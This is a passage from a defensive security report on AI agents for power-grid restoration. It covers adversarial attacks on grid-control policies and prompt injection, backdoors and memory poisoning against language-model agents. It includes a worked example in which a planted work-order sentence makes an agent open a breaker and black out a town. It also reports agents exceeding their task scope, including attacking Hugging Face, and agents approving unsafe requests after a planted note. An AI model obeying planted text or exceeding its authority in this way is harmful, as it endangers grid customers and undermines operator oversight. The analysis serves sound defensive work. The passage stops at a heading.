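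Real neural networks are more complicated but often behave roughly like this when their inputs change only slightly. A policy can therefore do well in tests with random noise and still fail against an attacker. Close scores also occur in practice, as Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021) found in *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*, where their policy for rearranging a grid gave its best actions very similar scores.

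An attacker can mislead a trained policy while leaving the state estimate close to the truth. An operator who sees the same estimate might not notice the change and might choose the same step as before. To mislead anyone who uses the estimate, including an operator, the attacker has to distort it enough to make the wrong step look right.

An optimizer can also change its answer abruptly when two plans score almost the same, but it checks both plans against the grid's limits. A policy usually learns those limits from penalties during training. *Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization for Power Distribution System Restoration* (2025), for example, rewards agents for restoring load and subtracts a penalty for breaking limits. Such a penalty trains a policy to avoid breaking limits in situations like those it trained on, but doesn't check the policy's actions once it is deployed.

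### What the attacker has to know

An attacker with a copy of the policy can calculate which way to shift each reading (a white-box attack). In a black-box attack, the attacker has no copy but may be able to send the policy inputs and see its actions, which is enough to estimate the same directions. Chen and colleagues' program did this in less than half a second per step.

An attacker who can see only a policy's past readings and actions can train a substitute model to imitate it, then design the attack using the substitute. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah, 2024) demonstrates this on the battery controller of a simulated building. The attack worked, but it had to distort the readings more than an attack designed with direct access to the policy to get a similar effect. Keeping a policy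 secret therefore makes an attack harder but does not rule it out.

### The early experiments, 2021 to 2024

Chen and colleagues gave their attacker only query access and limited the changes to 5% of the normalized readings. One task was to regulate voltage on a simulated 39-bus grid, where a lower penalty means better control. Without an attack, one learned policy had an average penalty of 1.42, and a conventional controller that used a simplified model of the grid had one of 1.41. Under attack, the policy's penalty rose to 8.21 and the controller's to 2.44. This suggests that much of the weakness comes from the learned policy and not from the false data alone.

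Their second task came from Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions in which software operates a simulated transmission grid. The attack cut the average reward from 202 to 42, while random noise cut it only to 169. But the policy survived only about 18 steps on average even without an attack, and results varied greatly between runs, so the policy may already have been fragile. Chen and colleagues also assumed, without testing, that such small changes would get past bad-data detection.

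The competition's winning agents were much better, but they had trouble with a different kind of attack. In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained an adversary that disconnects power lines without altering the readings. The main test grid had 36 substations and 59 lines, and an agent acted once per five-minute step for up to 864 steps, or three days. The adversary could cut one line every 50 steps, choosing from about a sixth of the lines. Lines whose loss would have caused an immediate blackout were excluded.

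The winner of one 2020 competition kept the grid running for 738 steps on average without an attack, but for only 35 when a trained adversary chose which power lines to cut. Random cuts were almost as damaging (55 steps), so this agent coped badly with unexpected outages in general. The winner of another competition lasted 864 steps without an attack, 104 with random cuts and 7 against the trained adversary.

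The adversary also worked against agents it had not trained on. After training against the first winner, it cut a third-place agent's survival from 451 steps to 98. Pan and colleagues conclude that it had learned which lines are critical. The result is therefore partly about the grid, since an operator or an optimizer might also have struggled after losing those lines. The experiment tested neither, so it can't show how much of the damage was due to reinforcement learning.

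*Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Emergency Control* (Wan, Zeng and Sun, 2022) tests a policy that decides how much load to disconnect at three buses after a fault on a simulated 39-bus grid. The voltage must recover to 95% of normal within four seconds. A simulated attacker feeds the policy false readings to try to make it disconnect nothing.

The average change to the readings was 0.06, on a scale where normal voltage is 1. Voltage was below the recovery standard 0.7% of the time without an attack and between 27% and 39% of the time with one. Older attacks that changed the readings by the same amount, but didn't push the policy toward a particular action, raised the figure only to 0.9%. The effect depended on which wrong action the attack produced. Similarly, Broda-Milian and colleagues found that an untargeted attack changed the battery controller's action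 for nearly every observation but had relatively little effect on power use.

Wan and colleagues assume that an attacker is most likely to alter the newest reading, so their defense replaces it with the older reading that differs most from it. In the main tests, this reduced the share of time below the standard to between 0.7% and 16%. When the program used the defense at every step, the share fell below 5%. The defense also did almost no harm when there was no attack. They discuss how an attacker who knew about the defense might respond, but report no experiment with such an attacker.

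### What adversarial training buys

Pan and colleagues also used their adversary for adversarial training, in which a policy practices on situations deliberately made difficult. They trained the first competition winner normally for 100 rounds, then for another 100 while an adversary cut lines. The table shows how many steps the agent then survived on average.

| Adversary during training | No attack | Random cuts | Trained adversary |
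|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 65 | 46 |
| Random cuts | 746 | 102 | 24 |
| Random cuts, favoring heavily loaded lines | 776 | 91 | 39 |
| Trained adversary | 864 | 308 | 333 |

Practice against the trained adversary improved results in every column, and the agent no longer had any blackouts when nobody attacked it. But when the adversary attacked, the agent still lasted less than half of the three days. Practice against random cuts didn't help against the trained adversary.

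The 333-step figure may also be too optimistic, because the agent trained against one fixed adversary and the test seems to have used the same one. A real attacker could train a new adversary against the improved agent to look for remaining weaknesses.

The mathematics of the method explains this limit. Adversarial training looks for the policy that does best under the worst allowed change:

max over θ of min over δ of J(θ, δ), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every reading i

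Here θ stands for the policy's weights, δ for the changes to its readings, J for the total reward, and ε for the largest change allowed to any one reading. Even fully successful training protects only against changes within ε. If ε is 10% and an attacker replaces a reading with zero, the change is ten times the largest one the policy trained on. In practice, the protection is even weaker, because training uses the worst changes a program can find, which may not be the worst possible. Cutting a line is a different kind of attack, since it changes the grid itself.

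Designers can't simply choose a very large ε. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that attacks that are too strong can make the task impossible during training, so the policy learns nothing, while weak ones add little protection. *A cascading policy learning framework for enhancing power grid resilience* similarly criticizes earlier power grid defenses because their effectiveness depends on the attacks their designers anticipated.

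### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has improved both the defenses and the tests. In *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, Chung and Zhang (2026) compared two attacks on a policy that controls voltage on a simulated 123-bus feeder. Both attacks are allowed to change voltage readings by up to 0.1, which apparently means 10% of normal voltage. The weaker attack calculates its changes in one step, and the stronger one refines them over 20 steps.

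| Training | Violations under the weaker attack | Violations under the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 3,000 | 5,437 |
| Against the weaker attack | 0 | 257 |
| Against the stronger attack | 0 | 0 |

These totals cover 50 simulated days, and a violation means that a bus voltage was more than 5% away from normal. The zeros are an improvement on the 2021 results. However, the two attacks are similar and have the same size limit, so the last row shows that training against a strong attack protects against a weaker one of the same kind. It doesn't show protection against missing readings or false breaker positions. The ordinary policy was also a weak starting point, with 650 violations even without an attack.

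*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) proposes a framework for measuring these two qualities in agents that relieve overloaded power lines. In a simulated grid, separate programs disturb the agent's inputs to imitate natural disruptions and deliberate attacks. The work is part of AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for operating networks such as power grids.

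Tjhay and colleagues present the framework as a way to fill a gap in the European Union's AI Act, which requires robustness in high-risk sectors but gives no detailed method for measuring it. In February, AI4REALNET (2026) presented the project's later plans, in which the software is an assistant with an alarm function and a screen for working with the operator.

Policies have also become better at working with few measurements. In *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids*, Hoppe, Bouchkati and colleagues (2026) tested a controller on the layout of a real German network where only 10% of the buses report measurements. The controller reduced the total size of limit violations by 98.9%, and random measurement noise hardly affected this. Errors in the grid model were harder to handle, though the controller still removed most violations. But nobody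 tried to deceive the controller, and the same buses always reported, whereas after a blackout the set of working sensors changes from hour to hour.

The recent experiment closest to a newly started island involves a policy that keeps voltage and frequency steady in a microgrid running on its own. *Impact Analysis of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Wide-Area Microgrid Control* (2025) reports that subtle manipulation made control significantly worse and escaped conventional monitoring. Large false readings impaired the controller's observations more but were easier for operators to detect.

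### Does this carry over to restoration?

None of these experiments attacked a policy while it was restoring a grid, so their survival times and violation counts are weak evidence of how often a restoration would fail. But a restoration policy should have the same weakness, because it would be the same kind of neural network with the same kind of inputs.

Results are likely to be worse in a restoration, which can take many steps, each dependent on the ones before. If an attacker had a 1% chance of flipping any given step, independently of the others, the chance of at least one wrong step would be 10% over ten steps and 63% over a hundred. An attacker who can wait for the step where a flip does the most harm needs to flip only a few. An agent on a running grid can often undo a poor switching decision five minutes later, but a wrong step in a restoration may trip the only generator in an island,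 forcing operators to start that island again.

Some defenses would also work less well during restoration. Wan and colleagues' defense assumes that current readings resemble those from a moment ago, but closing a breaker can change every reading in an island at once. Broda-Milian and colleagues found that false readings stood out most clearly when they compared each reading with the previous one, but this test has the same problem during switching. Blank readings, which would be suspicious on a healthy grid, are normal after a blackout, so an attacker could blank out a few without attracting attention.

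Restoration, however, gives people more time. Wan and colleagues' policy had seconds to act, while operators rebuilding a grid may wait half an hour between blocks of load. An agent or operator can use that time to check a proposed step against a second calculation or ask a crew to read a meter. An outsider would also find it harder to copy a restoration policy by watching it, because large blackouts are rare and would provide few real decisions to record. An attacker who obtained logs of simulated exercises could still use the decisions recorded there.

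It is less clear whether switching decisions are harder to manipulate than continuous ones. When Broda-Milian and colleagues gave the same type of policy a fixed list of actions instead of a continuous range, the effect of the attack fell by about three-fourths. But when Wan and colleagues tried attacks designed for one policy on two others, the one with yes-or-no actions was affected more. Those two policies also used different learning methods, so the first comparison is cleaner. However, it involved a battery, where a neighboring action is usually almost as good, whereas closing the wrong breaker can be far worse than closing the right one.

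The case that restoration is worse seems stronger for a policy that acts alone, because extra time helps only if someone uses it to get information that the attacker hasn't changed. Designers can also avoid much of the problem by using an optimizer, since a policy's main advantage is a near-instant answer and most restoration steps don't need one. Where a faster response matters, as when a generator trips, relays and governors already provide it.

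## How can the agent itself be attacked or exceed its authority?

A trained policy takes in numbers and returns an action. A language-model agent also reads work orders, alarm notes and messages, keeps a memory, and runs other programs, so an attacker has more ways to influence it. Even without an attack, it can go beyond what its operators allowed.

### What an attacker could corrupt

| Part of the agent | What it does | What corruption could mean in a restoration |
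|---|---|---|
| Model | Chooses the next step | The agent performs well in every exercise but picks a harmful step when a hidden trigger appears |
| Instructions | Set its goals, priorities and limits | It reconnects housing before a hospital, or stops asking for approval |
| Memory | Keeps notes from earlier steps and shifts | It energizes a damaged line because a false note says a crew repaired it |
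| Tools | Calculate power flows, look up records, send commands | A tampered solver reports an overloaded line as safe |
| Credentials | Make the control system accept its commands | An attacker operates switches without using the agent at all |
| Software updates | Replace any of the other parts | One bad update reaches every utility that uses the agent |
| Messages from other agents | Report what is happening elsewhere | It counts on 10 MW of spare generation that a neighboring island doesn't have |

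*From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025) describes hidden triggers, called backdoors, that attackers can plant in a model. These are especially hard to find in a restoration agent because a utility can test it only in exercises, and a backdoor that responds to something found only in a real blackout wouldn't show up in them.

An agent's memory has a similar weakness. Large blackouts are rare, so a false note could stay there for years before it affects a decision. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) measured how often attackers could plant false memories. With only a simple defensive instruction in place, attempts to plant memories meant to change a model's behavior succeeded 0% to 97% of the time, depending on the model. A more carefully optimized instruction cut the highest rate to about 6%. A utility could also clear the agent's memory before each restoration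 and let it store only facts that an operator has confirmed.

An attack on one agent can spread to the agents it works with. In the simulated robot teams of *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), an instruction planted in one agent could spread to its teammates through a shared prompt. Giving each agent its own call to the language model reduced the spread but didn't end it, because the agents still shared a memory. A utility that ran one agent per grid island would have the same problem if the agents shared one log.

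Even an update that nobody has tampered with can cause problems. If the supplier replaces the model with a newer version, the agent may no longer behave as it did in the utility's tests.

### How planted text becomes a switching command

In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material that a language model reads, and the model follows it as an instruction. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) gives the example of a tampered work order containing an instruction for an agent to open a heavily loaded line to clear a diagnostic code.

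Suppose two parallel lines supply a partly restored town that draws 60 MW. Each line carries 30 MW and is rated for 40 MW. An attacker adds a sentence to the work order for one line, saying that its breaker, number 12, must be open before a relay can reset. The agent requests "open breaker 12". The other line now carries all 60 MW, 150% of its rating, so a relay disconnects it and the town loses power again. The generators suddenly have 60 MW of excess output and may trip too.

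A format check can't prevent this, because "open" is an allowed action, breaker 12 exists, and the command has every required field. The danger comes from the load on the other line, which doesn't appear in the command. The same command would be harmless if the town drew only 35 MW, and correct if the line really had a fault.

In Rafy's simulation of a 14-bus grid, format checking stopped none of 421 unsafe commands, and a filter that looked for suspicious phrases stopped 211. This is largely because Rafy made every unsafe command well formed and put the phrases in only some kinds of planted text. The results illustrate the argument but don't measure how well such filters work in practice.

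A power-flow check would catch the overload if its data were correct. It wouldn't catch a planted instruction that keeps every line within its limits, such as one to reconnect housing before the hospital. It also wouldn't catch one that makes the agent wait, which does harm because substation batteries keep running down during a restoration. *SentryBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents in public-safety work, counts both unwarranted action and failure to respond to a real emergency as failures.

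*LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) traces prompt injection to a failure to separate instructions from data. The model receives both the operator's instructions and the contents of the work order as text, and nothing in the text reliably marks which has authority.

The agent has to obey a crew's note saying that people are working on a line and nobody may energize it, so designers can't make it ignore every instruction in a field document. A safer rule would let a field document stop a step but never start one or cancel a check. An attacker could still slow the restoration with false warnings, but operators could call the crew to verify each one.

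### What tests on current models have found

Of the three grid studies that simulate such attacks, two used a real language model. In the third, by Rafy, the commands came from a random generator set to choose an unsafe action 84% of the time under attack. Rafy warns against reading this figure as any model's failure rate.

Xia tested three current Claude models (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5) against the false solar data described earlier. The agents had to decide whether solar installations could export more power, and could also read smart meters that the attacker didn't control. They checked these meters without being told to in at least 89% of cases, and none of their 174 decisions on unsafe requests led to a violation.

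Xia then added a note, supposedly from the company managing the solar installations, saying that verification wasn't required. Haiku approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters in the wrong places, and Opus approved none. When the agents' instructions spelled out how to check a request, the note caused no violations.

These are low rates, but the sample is small. Even Opus's zero out of 29 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 12%. The agents were also making decisions about solar exports on a working feeder, not restoring power.

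The test in *SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is closer to a restoration because the grid starts with overloaded lines and takes several steps to recover. The agent used Qwen3-14B, an open model, and a separate program tested each action on a copy of the grid and rejected the harmful ones. In 60 attacked runs with this program, the agent never left the grid worse off than doing nothing would have, and never reported a recovery that hadn't happened. All the published attack results come from runs with the program, so they don't show how often the attacks misled the model itself. However, the program rejected far more actions under prompt injection, which suggests that those attacks often misled the model.

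Half of those 60 attacks were meant only to stall the agent. The study measures recovery separately, so it didn't count an attack as successful merely for keeping the grid from recovering, even though such an attack would leave customers without power.

Tests outside the power sector have found much higher rates. *IterInject* (2026) ran 248 injection cases against each of four open models. The attacks succeeded in 35% of cases against GLM-5.1, 60% against MiniMax-M2.7, 65% against Qwen3.5-27B and 96% against DeepSeek-V4-Flash. By the paper's count, 616 of the 635 successes came only after a program had revised the planted text in response to earlier attempts. (The average number of attempts it gives for DeepSeek is too low to fit that count, so the exact split is uncertain.)

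An attacker may get only one try during a real blackout but can practice beforehand on any publicly available model. Xia's test used a fixed note, so its low rates may partly reflect a weak attack.

In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), instructions planted in industrial documents succeeded in 1,953 of 3,000 trials (65%). Instructions to falsify the model's output worked best, with a 97% success rate in predictive maintenance tasks. The models in that study wrote documents and didn't control equipment. But a restoration agent could later rely on a falsified maintenance record without reading the planted instructions, so a filter that checks the agent's inputs for such instructions wouldn't detect the attack.

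Written rules offer only partial protection. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, asked DeepSeek and Claude models to fill in the details of a product offer, while a planted note claimed that the offer required personal data. The models included forbidden data in 40 of 90 sessions with a written policy restricting its use. Under the strictest policy, the two DeepSeek versions never included it, but the three Claude versions did in 8 of 18 sessions. Xia's written checking rules worked better, perhaps because they told the agent what to do as well as what to avoid, but neither study tested this explanation.

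*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) simulates the control room of a nuclear plant, not a grid. Depending on the model, 8.7% to 12.1% of replayed attack sessions ended with the plant losing a critical safety function.

Attack success rates range from zero to nearly 100%, depending on the model, the task, the defenses and how many attempts the attacker gets. None is a usable estimate for a restoration agent. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, found the same gaps in power systems as in three other engineering fields, including a lack of standard tests and of safety guarantees that hold under attack. A utility would have to test its own agent with its own documents and tools, and repeat the tests after each update.

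### Acting outside the assigned scope

An agent can also exceed its authority while pursuing the goal it was given. In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating the hacking abilities of a large group of agents that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concludes that these agents probably carried out a real attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the research organization METR, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them.

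The UK AI Security Institute has seen agents leave their assigned scope in simulation. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute tested Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off.

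Skipping a required approval would be dangerous in an agent with switching credentials. Suppose an operator tells an agent to restore a district as fast as possible but to get approval for each step. If the agent's credentials work on every breaker, only its instructions make it wait. If it skipped an approval to save time, the breakers would still respond. To enforce the limit, the control system has to reject any command that lacks an operator's approval.

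These incidents involved general-purpose agents in hacking tests, with tools suited to hacking, so they don't show that a narrow restoration agent would do the same. Chowdhury and Li's restoration framework, by contrast, can only pick from a list of actions written by another program. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) describes a similarly limited assistant for transmission control rooms. Its language model can run only approved analysis tools, and an operator has to approve any action that affects anything outside the analysis.

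Xia's agents were mostly too cautious. With accurate data and records, they allowed only 68% to 76% of the extra solar power that would have been safe. In 7 of the 1,027 cases where they tried out part of a request, they pushed the feeder past its voltage limit, by at most 0.07%.

How narrow an agent is depends on what its software lets it do, not on its job description. If a utility gave a restoration agent a command line and network access to repair communications as well, the agent would have some of the same means as the agents in OpenAI's evaluation. Restoration could create pressure to do this, because the blackout may have disabled the tools the agent needs.

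### Stolen credentials

An attacker who steals the agent's credentials can send commands without having to mislead the model, because the control system will accept them as if the agent had sent them. Operators may be slow to notice, since an agent could legitimately send commands at any hour and in quick succession.

*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) warns that weak authentication, broad permissions and poor rate limits let attackers gain further access through an agent. Narrow permissions reduce the damage an attacker can do, but they also restrict what the agent can do. During a restoration, a utility could give the agent credentials that work on only one electrical island and expire at the end of the shift.

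In the early stages of restoration, if operators wait half an hour between blocks of load, a limit of one reconnection every ten minutes would rarely delay them. It would limit a thief to six reconnections an hour, though even one bad reconnection can black out a small island. The limit shouldn't apply to disconnecting load, which operators may need to do at once to save an island.

Rafy's design gives the agent no credentials for equipment. The agent sends each request to a separate program, which checks it before passing it on. Someone who takes over the agent still has to get each command past that check. Rafy's safety proof assumes that every command goes through the program, so the protection fails if an attacker steals the program's credentials or if the switches also accept commands from elsewhere.

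After a cyberattack, the utility would want to cancel the old credentials, which the intruder may have copied, and issue new ones. That requires a working server, which may be without power or under the intruder's control. Until the server is back and staff have checked it, it is safer to keep the agent at the advise level and have people send the commands.

### When the model runs in someone else's data center

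Many experimental agents depend on a language model that runs on the provider's computers. Chowdhury and Li's framework depends on OpenAI, for example, and Xia's agents depend on Anthropic. If the connection to the provider fails, the agent can't choose its next action.

The model provider's data center may be far from the blackout and have its own generators. The connection to it is probably more vulnerable because it runs through the local telecommunications network and the utility's building, where backup power can fail, as it did at Transelec in Chile. A utility may have cut its internet connection to keep an intruder out, which would also cut off the remote model.

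Losing access to the model between steps is less serious if every step leaves the grid in a condition that operators can maintain. If a plan energizes a long line before connecting the shunt reactor, losing access between those two steps could leave the island with a high voltage. The agent's software could instead send both commands as one sequence from an on-site computer, with the reactor connected first.

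A utility can also run an open model itself. Qwen3-14B, the model that Zhou and colleagues used, is small enough to run on a single well-equipped computer. The utility would have to protect and update the model and supply backup power for it. The *IterInject* results show that open models can be easy to mislead, though that test included no closed models for comparison.

The utility needs a way to continue without the model, whichever one it uses. Chowdhury and Li's framework falls back on a fixed rule when the model's output is unusable. That rule could also take over when no output arrives, but their 118-bus tests never triggered it, so they don't show how well it restores power. Operators would need to practice with the fallback, or with no agent at all.

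## Does testing each action on a model of the grid make it safe?

A utility can limit the damage from a misled agent by putting a separate program between the agent and the switches. The program simulates each step the agent proposes on a model of the grid and allows it only if the simulated grid stays within its limits. This power-flow check can catch many of the agent's own mistakes, but it is much weaker when it relies on the same false data as the agent. Most checks also calculate only the state the grid settles into after a step, so they can miss a newly started island collapsing before it settles.

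### What the check guarantees

Rafy's TwinGridShield, a simple example, checks each command's format and then calculates the resulting power flows. It releases the command only if the grid stays in one piece, every line and generator stays within its limits, and the amount of load disconnected stays below a maximum. If the command fails any of these tests, nothing changes on the grid, and an operator receives a list of the limits it would have broken.

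Rafy proves that no released command can break these limits if three conditions hold:

1. Every command goes through the check.
2. The equipment carries out only commands that the check has released.
3. The model predicts the result of each command exactly.

To prove this, let f(x, a) be the state that the model predicts after action a in state x, and let S be the set of states within the limits. The check releases action a only if f(x, a) is in S, so if the prediction is exact, the real grid also ends up in S. In practice, the three conditions are hard to meet.

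Safety rules need enforcement. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* describes a software layer whose four safety rules held in all 1,416 test runs with four language models. Without the layer, one of the models carried out every restricted action without approval.

During restoration, an approved action can become unsafe before the agent carries it out, because crews and relays also change the grid. Suppose the check approves a switching step at 10:00, a crew connects another block of customers at 10:01, and the agent sends its command at 10:02. The check simulated the grid without those customers. A utility could make each approval expire after a short time, or cancel it whenever a breaker opens or closes.

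Rafy tested TwinGridShield in 500 simulated attacks on a 14-bus grid, in which 421 of the proposed commands were unsafe. TwinGridShield released none of the unsafe commands and blocked no safe ones. Rafy set the rate of unsafe proposals (about 84%) and didn't measure it on a language model. The test also used TwinGridShield's own grid model to decide which commands were unsafe, so the result shows that the program follows its own rules, not that those rules keep a real grid safe. Chowdhury and Li's test of their restoration framework has the same limitation, because they used one simulation as both the check and the test grid.

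TwinGridShield would need changes before a restoration agent could use it. The only switching commands in the test opened lines, whereas restoration mostly closes them. The program also treats any split of the grid into islands as unsafe, but a grid being restored from several black starts is already split. Its simplified calculation leaves out voltage and reactive power, so it can't detect the overvoltage that an unloaded line causes. Chowdhury and Li's check uses the full calculation and would reject such a step if given correct data.

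There is better evidence that these checks catch an agent's own mistakes. *GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) simulated a rural network of 97 buses run by three programs. One forecasts demand and renewable output, one estimates voltages, and a small language model controls batteries and limits renewable generation. The researchers inserted errors into the programs' messages, such as wrong units and reversed signs. Without protection, the language model's faulty actions reached the simulated equipment about 38 times in each 16-day run. An ordinary power-flow check, combined with a second request to the model and automatic correction of the action, stopped all of them. The meters in these tests had only ordinary noise and gaps, so the check had sound data.

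### When the model or the data is wrong

Rafy also tested what happens when the third condition fails. In one experiment, the real demand at each bus differed from the recorded demand by a random amount up to a set maximum. In another, every line's real rating was lower than its recorded rating. The table shows the share of unsafe commands that the check accepted.

| Size of the error | Demand wrong in either direction | Real line ratings too low |
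|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.9% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 16.9% |
| 20% | 5.6% | 30.1% |

Wrong line ratings do more harm than random errors in demand, because the rating errors all go in the same direction, while demand errors partly cancel when one bus draws more than expected and another draws less. If the records rate a line at 100 MW but it can carry only 80 MW, the check will accept a step that loads it to 90 MW.

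After a blackout, demand errors wouldn't cancel this way, because cold load pickup raises demand on nearly every reconnected feeder. The increase averaged 63% in measurements by Hachmann and colleagues, three times the largest error Rafy tested. Ignoring it always makes the step look safer than it is, so a check for restoration should simulate each block at its expected peak demand.

A safety margin can compensate for uncertain data, but its size is hard to choose. Bahi and Masrur first set a voltage margin of 0.17% of normal, which was based on tests with clean voltage estimates and meant to cover 95% of prediction errors. At the steps where the program had to correct an action, this margin covered only 33% of the errors, so they had to make it almost four times as large. Nearly all of the error came from the voltage estimates rather than the grid model, so a more accurate model would hardly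 have helped. Their system also missed most messages that repeated old but consistent values, which resemble the frozen readings from a substation that has lost its communications.

### When the agent and the check share evidence

An attacker can make a margin much less useful by choosing false data that stays just inside it. Xia tested this on the 123-bus feeder described earlier, where a request to export more solar power is unsafe if it would push any voltage above 105% of normal. The power-flow check used only the operator's records and measurements, while a separate simulation held the feeder's true state.

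Xia generated 1,654 deliberately difficult cases, in which every unsafe request would have ended just above the limit and every safe one within 1% below it. When the data and records were correct, the check and bad-data detection together approved only 3% of unsafe requests and rejected 3% of safe ones.

During the attack on solar data described earlier, the check approved 95% of the 147 unsafe requests. It calculated the effect of each request correctly but started from the same false voltage as the agent, so its approval added no assurance that a request was safe.

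Xia compared several ways to strengthen the check:

| Check | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests rejected with correct data |
|---|---|---|
| Power-flow check with bad-data detection | 95% | 3% |
| With a 0.5% voltage margin | 71% | 51% |
| With a 1% voltage margin | 22% | 100% |
| Reads the solar data again and compares | 94% | 3% |
| Compares the estimate with four customer meters | 58% | 4% |
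| Recalculates the result from the four meters | 3.2% | 21% |
| Recalculates, then tries part of the request first | 3.1% | 22% |

Reading the solar data again didn't help because the attacker could send the same false values twice. The larger margin stopped most of the attacks, but only by rejecting every safe request. The customer meters report through a separate channel that the simulated attacker didn't control, but simply comparing their readings with the estimate still missed more than half of the unsafe requests.

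### Why independent readings should overrule the estimate

This example shows why the last three rows of the table differ so much. Suppose the true voltage at a customer's connection is 104.5% of normal, and a request would raise it by 0.8 percentage points to 105.3%, which is over the limit. The attacker lowers the estimate to 104.0%, so the ordinary check predicts 104.8% and approves the request.

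A customer meter at that location reads 104.5%. If the program only compares the meter with the estimate, it finds a gap of 0.5 points. The meter's typical error is about 0.3 points, so a gap of that size isn't unusual and the program raises no alarm.

The better method ignores the estimated voltage and tests the safety claim directly:

y + Δv ≤ V_max + τ

Here y is the meter reading, Δv is the rise that the grid model predicts, V_max is the voltage limit, and τ is a tolerance, which was zero in the table. In the example, 104.5 + 0.8 = 105.3, so the program rejects the request. When a request passes, the true voltage at that meter can exceed the limit by at most the sum of the tolerance, the meter's error and the error in the predicted rise. This bound holds even if the rest of the estimate is false.

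A utility might instead add the customer meters to its state estimation software, since the software is designed to combine measurements. Xia compared the two approaches using the same four meters, with both tuned to reject the same share of safe requests. Recalculating from the meters let through 8% of unsafe requests, while the estimator let through 32%. (The 8% is higher than the 3% in the table because this setting rejected fewer safe requests.)

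The estimator did worse because the true readings are only a few of its many inputs, and it gives similar weight to false solar data that look about as accurate. In the earlier example of a 10 MW flow, two false meters outweighed a true one in much the same way. In Xia's test, the four true readings typically moved the estimate only 16% of the way back to the true voltage. The voltage estimate in the example would rise from 104.0% to 104.08%, and the check would still approve the request.

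Giving the solar data very little weight in the estimator closed most of the gap, reducing its unsafe approvals to about 10%. But the operator has to know in advance which source to distrust. When the attacker controlled only the data of the installations making the request, the estimator with reduced weights let through fewer unsafe requests than the direct test did. A utility that has identified one compromised data provider may therefore do better with the reweighted estimator, while one that doesn't know how far an intruder has got has more reason to test the claim directly.

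When Xia adapted the attacks to each check, 20% of unsafe requests passed the independent check and 78% passed the estimator with the added meters. The 20% figure is from after a correction to the independent check's predictions. Without that correction the check had failed badly, which shows that the predicted change needs trustworthy inputs as much as the starting voltage does.

The independent check also blocks some useful power by rejecting safe requests. A safe request that would end at 104.8% fails if the meter reads 0.3 points too high. The program rejected 56% of safe requests within 0.25 points of the limit, but only 1% of those between 0.75 and 1 point below it. Operators could therefore reserve the extra test for steps predicted to end close to the limit.

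### Wrong records can mislead both

Shared evidence can fail without an attack. Many local feeders have three sets of wires, called phases, and a utility's records may place a solar installation on the wrong one. When Xia introduced this error, the ordinary check approved 42% of unsafe requests. Recalculating from customer meters reduced this only to 28%, because the records used to interpret the meters contained the same error.

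A trial step helped more. The program allowed a quarter or half of the requested increase, then compared the measured voltage change with the prediction. Together with the recalculation, this reduced unsafe approvals to 12%. Many of the remaining errors followed quarter-size trials, where the gap between measurement and prediction was hard to distinguish from meter noise. A larger trial would make the gap clearer but could itself push the voltage over the limit.

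When a switch's position was recorded incorrectly, an error that bad-data detection catches, the check approved no unsafe requests. But it also rejected every safe one, and would have kept doing so until someone corrected the record. On a working feeder, these rejections waste some solar power. During a restoration, they could stop an agent from re-energizing a substation before its battery runs out. The check therefore needs to report which measurement conflicts with which record, so that an operator knows where to send a crew.

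### Does it help to make the check compulsory?

The Claude models in Xia's trials usually read the independent meters without being told to, but a note claiming that verification was unnecessary led to a few unsafe approvals. Xia then applied the independent check to every decision the models made. The check stopped all 261 unsafe requests under false data, counting each model and test condition separately, and all but one of the 69 under wrong phase records.

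In another experiment, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 could run the complete check as a tool. In half of the runs, they could choose whether to use it. In the other half, the simulated grid accepted an approval only if it came with a token tied to the exact action and the evidence behind it. When the check was voluntary, Haiku used it in 93% of runs and Sonnet used it in all of them.

Making the check compulsory didn't reduce violations. Haiku had 10 violations among 164 unsafe requests when the check was voluntary and 12 when it was compulsory, and Sonnet had 11 and 14. These differences could be due to chance. Almost all the violations came from requests that the check had approved, usually because a phase record was wrong. Once an agent uses the check reliably, better evidence will therefore improve safety more than stricter enforcement.

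Making the check compulsory protects against an agent that would skip it. A simple program that never used the tool caused 72 violations when the check was voluntary and none when it was compulsory, although the grid then also blocked all its useful requests. For the two language models, the requirement reduced the safe solar power they released by only 2 to 5 percentage points. That loss seems acceptable, since a software update or a more persuasive note could change how often an agent checks. A token like Xia's could also solve the timing problem in restoration if it expired whenever the grid changed.

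### After a blackout, the independent meters may be dead

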